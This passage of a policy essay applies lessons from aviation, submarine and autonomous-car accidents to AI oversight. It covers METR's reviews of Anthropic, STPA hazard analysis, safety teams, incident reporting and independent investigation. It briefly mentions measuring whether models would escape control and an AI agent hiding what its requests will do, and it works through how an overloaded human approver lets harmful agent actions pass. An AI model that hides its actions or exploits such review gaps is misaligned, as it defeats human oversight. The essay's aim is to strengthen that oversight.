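The low estimate is weak reassurance, because models are quickly becoming more capable and the main reason for the estimate will not last. The review was also light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, which shows that it does not merely approve what the company writes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems that automate AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

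Access has improved since then. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It also specified that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which is an advantage over the FAA's delegation to Boeing's own employees. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analyses.

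Readers still cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This may be a reasonable compromise, since details of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous, but it means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

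Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers the lack of standards a more basic problem than the lack of access, and more access will not solve it. An auditor checks a claim against a standard, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. AI auditors have no equivalent of the FAA limits that a certification engineer could compare with Boeing's numbers.

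AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 nevertheless pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, one of the signers, reported in October that it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had entered.

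## Measures that place responsibility with those who control the design

Outside auditors can tell an AI company that its safeguards are weak, but only the company can change them. Five measures, most from older industries, make designers and managers deal with a flaw before an operator has to. The evidence that they work is uneven, and a company can adopt any of them on paper without becoming safer.

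### Testing the assumed response

A hazard analysis that relies on the operator contains a prediction, for example that a pilot will stop a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The designer can test this prediction by giving ordinary users their normal workload, triggering the fault without warning along with every alarm it would set off, and counting how many users respond correctly in time. Boeing left out the alarms when it tested pilots' responses to MCAS.

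Realistic tests can lead to design changes. In June 2019, while the 737 MAX was grounded, FAA pilots simulated a fault in a flight-control computer, and at least one took too long to recover. They were professional test pilots looking for problems, so ordinary crews would probably have done worse. The FAA treated the fault as potentially catastrophic, and Boeing changed the software so that the two flight-control computers check each other.

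Tests can also reveal what users wrongly believe about a system. In his study of the Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam, Dekker found that Boeing's manuals and training did not tell pilots that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter. The cockpit display showed "RETARD" both for an ordinary descent and for the landing mode that cut the power. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, but experience, however long, does not reliably make up for information missing from the manual. But tests can give false reassurance, as Boeing's simulator tests of altimeter faults did in 2004.

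Small tests are much better at disproving an assumption than at confirming it. If *n* crews in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the earlier worked example, a single-sensor design was acceptable only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed, and about 30,000 crews in a row would have to succeed to support that assumption. A designer who needs people to be that reliable should change the design instead of running a bigger test.

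Testing 30 crews for two hours each would cost $60,000 at an assumed simulator rate of $1,000 an hour, plus the pilots' time. A bad result can cost the manufacturer far more. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason not to look for evidence that pilots needed it. The manufacturer should therefore not choose the scenarios alone, and the regulator should see every result. The 2020 certification reform partly addresses this by making the FAA review such assumptions.

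### Hazard analysis that includes people and managers

Older hazard analysis methods mostly cover what happens if a part breaks. They work poorly for software, which can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause a crash, as MCAS did. Leveson writes that almost all software-related accidents have come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, and that nobody can put a meaningful probability on such a flaw.

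Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which turns her control model of accidents into a procedure for designers. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four steps. Applied to MCAS, they would go roughly like this:

1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is the death of the people aboard, and the dangerous condition is a nose-down stabiliser that the pilots cannot overcome.
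2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. It would include MCAS and the pilots, but also Boeing's managers and the FAA.
3. Ask of each command how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur, and change the design or the organisation to prevent it.

The third step uses the same four questions every time.

| Question | MCAS pushes the nose down | The pilots disconnect the trim motor |
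|---|---|---|
| What if this does not happen? | The aircraft may get closer to a stall | MCAS keeps pushing the nose down |
| What if it happens when it shouldn't? | The nose drops in normal flight | The pilots lose electric trim when they need it |
| What if the timing is wrong? | MCAS starts again just after the pilots have corrected it | The aircraft is already too far out of trim to correct by hand |
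| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | The stabiliser moves further than the pilots can counter | The pilots reconnect the motor and MCAS starts again |

Several of these answers describe what happened on the accident flights, though they would have been much harder to write in 2016. The important difference from Boeing's analysis is in the fourth step. An engineer who asks why pilots might not disconnect the motor soon finds that the manual does not mention MCAS and that the alarms suggest other problems. The same questions apply to managers, who can approve a larger stabiliser movement without asking anyone to repeat the failure analysis.

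The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods comes largely from its supporters. Leveson and John Thomas, who wrote the method's handbook, report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more. In some cases, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. Mylius cites a pilot project at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, Thomas co-wrote the account of that project, and it does not show what the same engineers would have found with another method.

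An independent comparison was less favourable to STPA. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, which examines a system part by part, to the same car collision-avoidance system and got similar results. STPA probably has its largest advantage where the danger comes from interactions among software, people and managers, which a study of one car system would hardly test.

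STPA produces long lists of problems without probabilities, so somebody has to decide which ones deserve money. Analysts will also miss anything they leave off the diagram, which is a particular problem with AI agents because they may find actions that nobody thought to list. Even so, Mylius found that leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of looking for hazards. STPA would improve on that even if it were no better than older methods.

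### A safety team that can stop a release

Finding a hazard does little good if the manager responsible for the launch date can ignore it. One remedy is to require approval from a safety team that has its own budget and reports to the chief executive or the board. The product team then has to show that the system is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the *Challenger* launch was unsafe.

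The best-known success is SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme that the US Navy created after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under SUBSAFE, the manager who answers for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement. Only a separate technical authority can do that, and a third group checks compliance. Both may rely only on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which includes observations, measurements and tests that someone else can verify but excludes predicted probabilities.

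According to Leveson, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before SUBSAFE, and lost none that was in the programme over the next 54 years. The *Scorpion* sank in 1968, but it had not received full certification. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost 18 submarines in that time. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of this large difference. The programme's narrow scope probably helped. It covers the systems that keep water out and bring a flooding submarine back to the surface, while other people are responsible for most other dangers.

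NASA had a safety staff in 1986, but nobody invited them to the discussion the night before the *Challenger* launch. The presidential commission called this NASA's "silent safety program". A safety team needs to take part in the decision, have the right to object, and know the facts. The FAA had the power to refuse to certify MCAS, but hardly anyone there knew what the software could do.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. The NTSB reported that after the crash Uber set up a separate safety department and made its operational safety and training teams independent of development. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. Uber expected a full safety management system to take four to five years. It agreed to sell the division in December 2020, so nobody will learn whether the new arrangement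 would have withstood deadline pressure.

AI developers have adopted parts of this approach. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab with review committees, board oversight and an executive safety officer responsible for decisions about scaling up its models. The lab acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations after deployment catch misaligned models or find effective remedies. A release that the safety officer stopped against the product team's wishes, together with a record of who could have reversed the decision, would be better evidence of the officer's independence than an organisation chart, which cannot show it.

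The main drawback of a strong safety team is that it delays products, including ones that were safe all along. Engineers on other teams may also start to treat safety as somebody else's job.

### Confidential reporting and just culture

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The accident helped persuade the FAA to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

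Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA cannot punish any of them. Its analysts may call the reporter with questions, and they remove the names before sharing the report. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it may still record a violation, but it will normally waive the penalty if the person reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the person must not have committed another violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

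People can report far more when they are protected from punishment. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and mostly free of punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase shows how much had gone unreported, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer. Uber, by contrast, encouraged its test operators to report their own violations, but few people would report using a phone at the wheel when the company treated it as grounds for dismissal.

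Collecting reports is useless if nobody has to act on them. The NTSB found that the FAA had failed to respond to data pointing to more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and aeroplanes at Washington's Reagan airport in three years, according to Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA's safety management system*. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. An organisation that invites reports therefore needs a named person who must answer each serious one by a set date. It should not treat the number of reports as a measure of danger, because a rise may only mean that people have begun to trust the reporting system.

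The hardest part of a just culture is deciding which mistakes to forgive. Most policies protect honest errors and punish recklessness, but the boundary between the two is vague. A common test is whether other people with the same training might well have done the same in that situation. The Three Mile Island operators pass easily, since the crew at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake. Vasquez probably fails, although nobody knows how many of Uber's other operators were also watching their phones.

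Dekker has argued in other work that who applies the test matters more than where a policy draws the line. A manager who set the workload has an interest in finding the operator reckless. Colleagues may be too forgiving, and prosecutors usually know from the start that someone has died. A panel that includes experienced operators from outside the department seems the least bad choice. It should first judge the conduct without being told how serious the harm was, because reviewers judge the same care more harshly when the injury is worse. However, no company can bind a prosecutor, so employees can never be certain that making a report is safe.

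AI reporting has developed mainly as a duty of companies. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and protects employees who raise concerns. Such deadlines are useful for serious harm but will leave most near misses unreported. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub that would also take reports of hazards. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. None of these arrangements gives an engineer who approved a bad command the confidential reporting and predictable limit on punishment that a pilot gets from NASA.

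### Investigation by an independent body

The NTSB does not build or regulate vehicles, so it can criticise both Boeing and the FAA. US law also keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses one less reason to stay silent. Its independence takes staff and time to maintain, since it leads or supports investigations of over 1,000 domestic accidents and incidents at once, according to its budget request.

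The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. After the collision near Washington, it made 33 recommendations to the FAA and judged the responses to 11 of them "unacceptable", as Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*. The FAA had not agreed to require a system that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the system could have warned the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before.

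Some proposals for AI would give the investigator more power. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could obtain whatever it needed to find the cause, and companies would have to make the security and safety changes it recommended. *Beyond Training* (2026) favours the aviation model, which separates reporting from liability and keeps operators, regulators and investigators apart. It warns that without these separations, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

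It is better to separate the agency that investigates failures from the one that orders changes, despite the FAA's record. An agency that did both would be partly responsible for the changes it ordered, and would have to investigate its own decision if one later failed. The regulator should have to adopt each of the investigator's recommendations or explain publicly why not. US law already requires the Department of Transportation to answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, which makes refusals visible but does not prevent them.

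In spring 2026 the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, published a plan for Utah's AI office to investigate failures of the tools it allows companies to test. The office would look for root causes instead of punishing anyone, and companies would pledge to publish the findings, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. The plan would be an inexpensive way to learn how such investigations work. But the same office exempts the companies from state rules, so it would sometimes have to investigate failures that resulted from its own exemptions.

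A Republican bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would make AI developers report serious failures to the federal government (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, November 2026) describes a proposal closer to an AI accident board. The United States already had a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which in 2024 blamed a preventable intrusion on Microsoft's inadequate security culture. But that board was based on an executive order and could not compel testimony, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another attack. A successor would need a basis in law, secure funding and the power to demand evidence.

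An AI board would also need the developer to preserve the exact version of the model, along with its instructions, permissions and logs, since investigators can replay an incident only if they have all of these. The European Union's AI Act leaves investigations largely to the companies. It requires providers to investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) found no specific requirement that they report their conclusions.

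### An approver with 48 seconds

Suppose that a company lets an AI agent maintain its computer systems, but a person must approve each action. The agent makes 600 requests in an eight-hour shift:

8 × 60 × 60 ÷ 600 = 48 seconds per request

If a proper check takes five minutes, the approver can do 96 in a shift, and the other 504 requests pass unchecked. Suppose six of the 600 requests are harmful and the approver chooses requests to check at random. Even if a proper check always detects a harmful request, the approver will catch about one of the six on average. Skimming every request for 48 seconds might catch obvious mistakes, but an agent's worst mistakes are often not obvious.

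Checking everything properly would take 50 hours of work per shift, or seven approvers. The company has cheaper options:

- **Fewer requests.** If 400 of the requests only read files or run tests, the agent can do these without asking.
- **Limited permissions.** If 50 would delete live data, the company can withhold that power from the agent and have an engineer do the deletions that are really needed.
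- **Reversible actions.** If 90 are edits that a backup can undo, the agent can make them at once.
- **Sampling by risk.** The approver can check 18 of those 90 edits afterwards, mostly ones that affect payments or logins.

That leaves 60 requests that need approval in advance. Together with the 18 later checks, they take six and a half hours, which leaves an hour and a half of the shift free. The approver still has to concentrate throughout that work, and experiments on monitoring give little reason to expect perfect attention. The company can measure how often the approver misses harmful requests by mixing in made-up ones that are blocked from running, much as airports test their screeners by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images. If the approver misses three in ten, the company's hazard analysis should use that miss rate.

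Each choice also changes who should answer for a failure.

| What goes wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| A harmful request passes because one person had 600 to approve | The manager who set the workload |
| An action that the company exempted from approval does damage | Whoever decided to exempt it |
| The agent deletes data because its permissions were too broad | Whoever granted the permissions |
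| A backup fails and nobody can undo an edit | The team responsible for backups |
| The sampling rule ranks a dangerous edit as low-risk | Whoever wrote the rule |
| The agent hides what a request will do | The agent's developer, and whoever chose to rely on its descriptions |
| The approver had five minutes and clear information but approved without reading | The approver |

If the company writes such a table before the agent starts work, managers can see which risks they are accepting, and after an accident it is harder to describe their decisions as user error. The table will not settle every case, because several things can go wrong at once, as in the Kiro incident, where broad permissions and the lack of a second approval both mattered. A company can also misuse the table by giving the approver a sensible workload on paper and then praising whoever clears requests fastest.

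### What operators should still answer for

Moving all responsibility to designers would be a mistake. Operators know things that designers don't, such as which alarm is faulty today or which customer depends on an old server. In Tyler, the hospital's physicist was able to reproduce the Therac-25's fault because an operator remembered exactly what she had typed. If a company had to answer for everything its operators did, it would have good reason to leave them no discretion, and it would lose the benefit of their knowledge.

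Responsibility can also give operators power. An airline captain who answers for the safety of a flight can refuse to take off in a faulty aircraft, and few managers will overrule the captain. An approver needs the same right to reject a request or stop the agent without having to prove that either is dangerous.

Some conduct is plainly reckless, such as McGee's repeated resetting of Autopilot and Vasquez's streaming. A policy that excused such conduct would be unfair to colleagues who do the job properly and would remove a useful deterrent. Punishment deters reckless choices much better than it deters honest slips, such as misreading a gauge, because people don't choose to make slips.

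The operator's share should therefore depend on how much time, information and authority the operator had. Leveson points out that operators cannot check a machine without some means of detecting its errors. The approver with 60 requests, who could have read them and did not, is in a similar position to Vasquez. It is fair to ask the approver with 600 why they never reported that the job was impossible, if the company gave them a safe way to do so.
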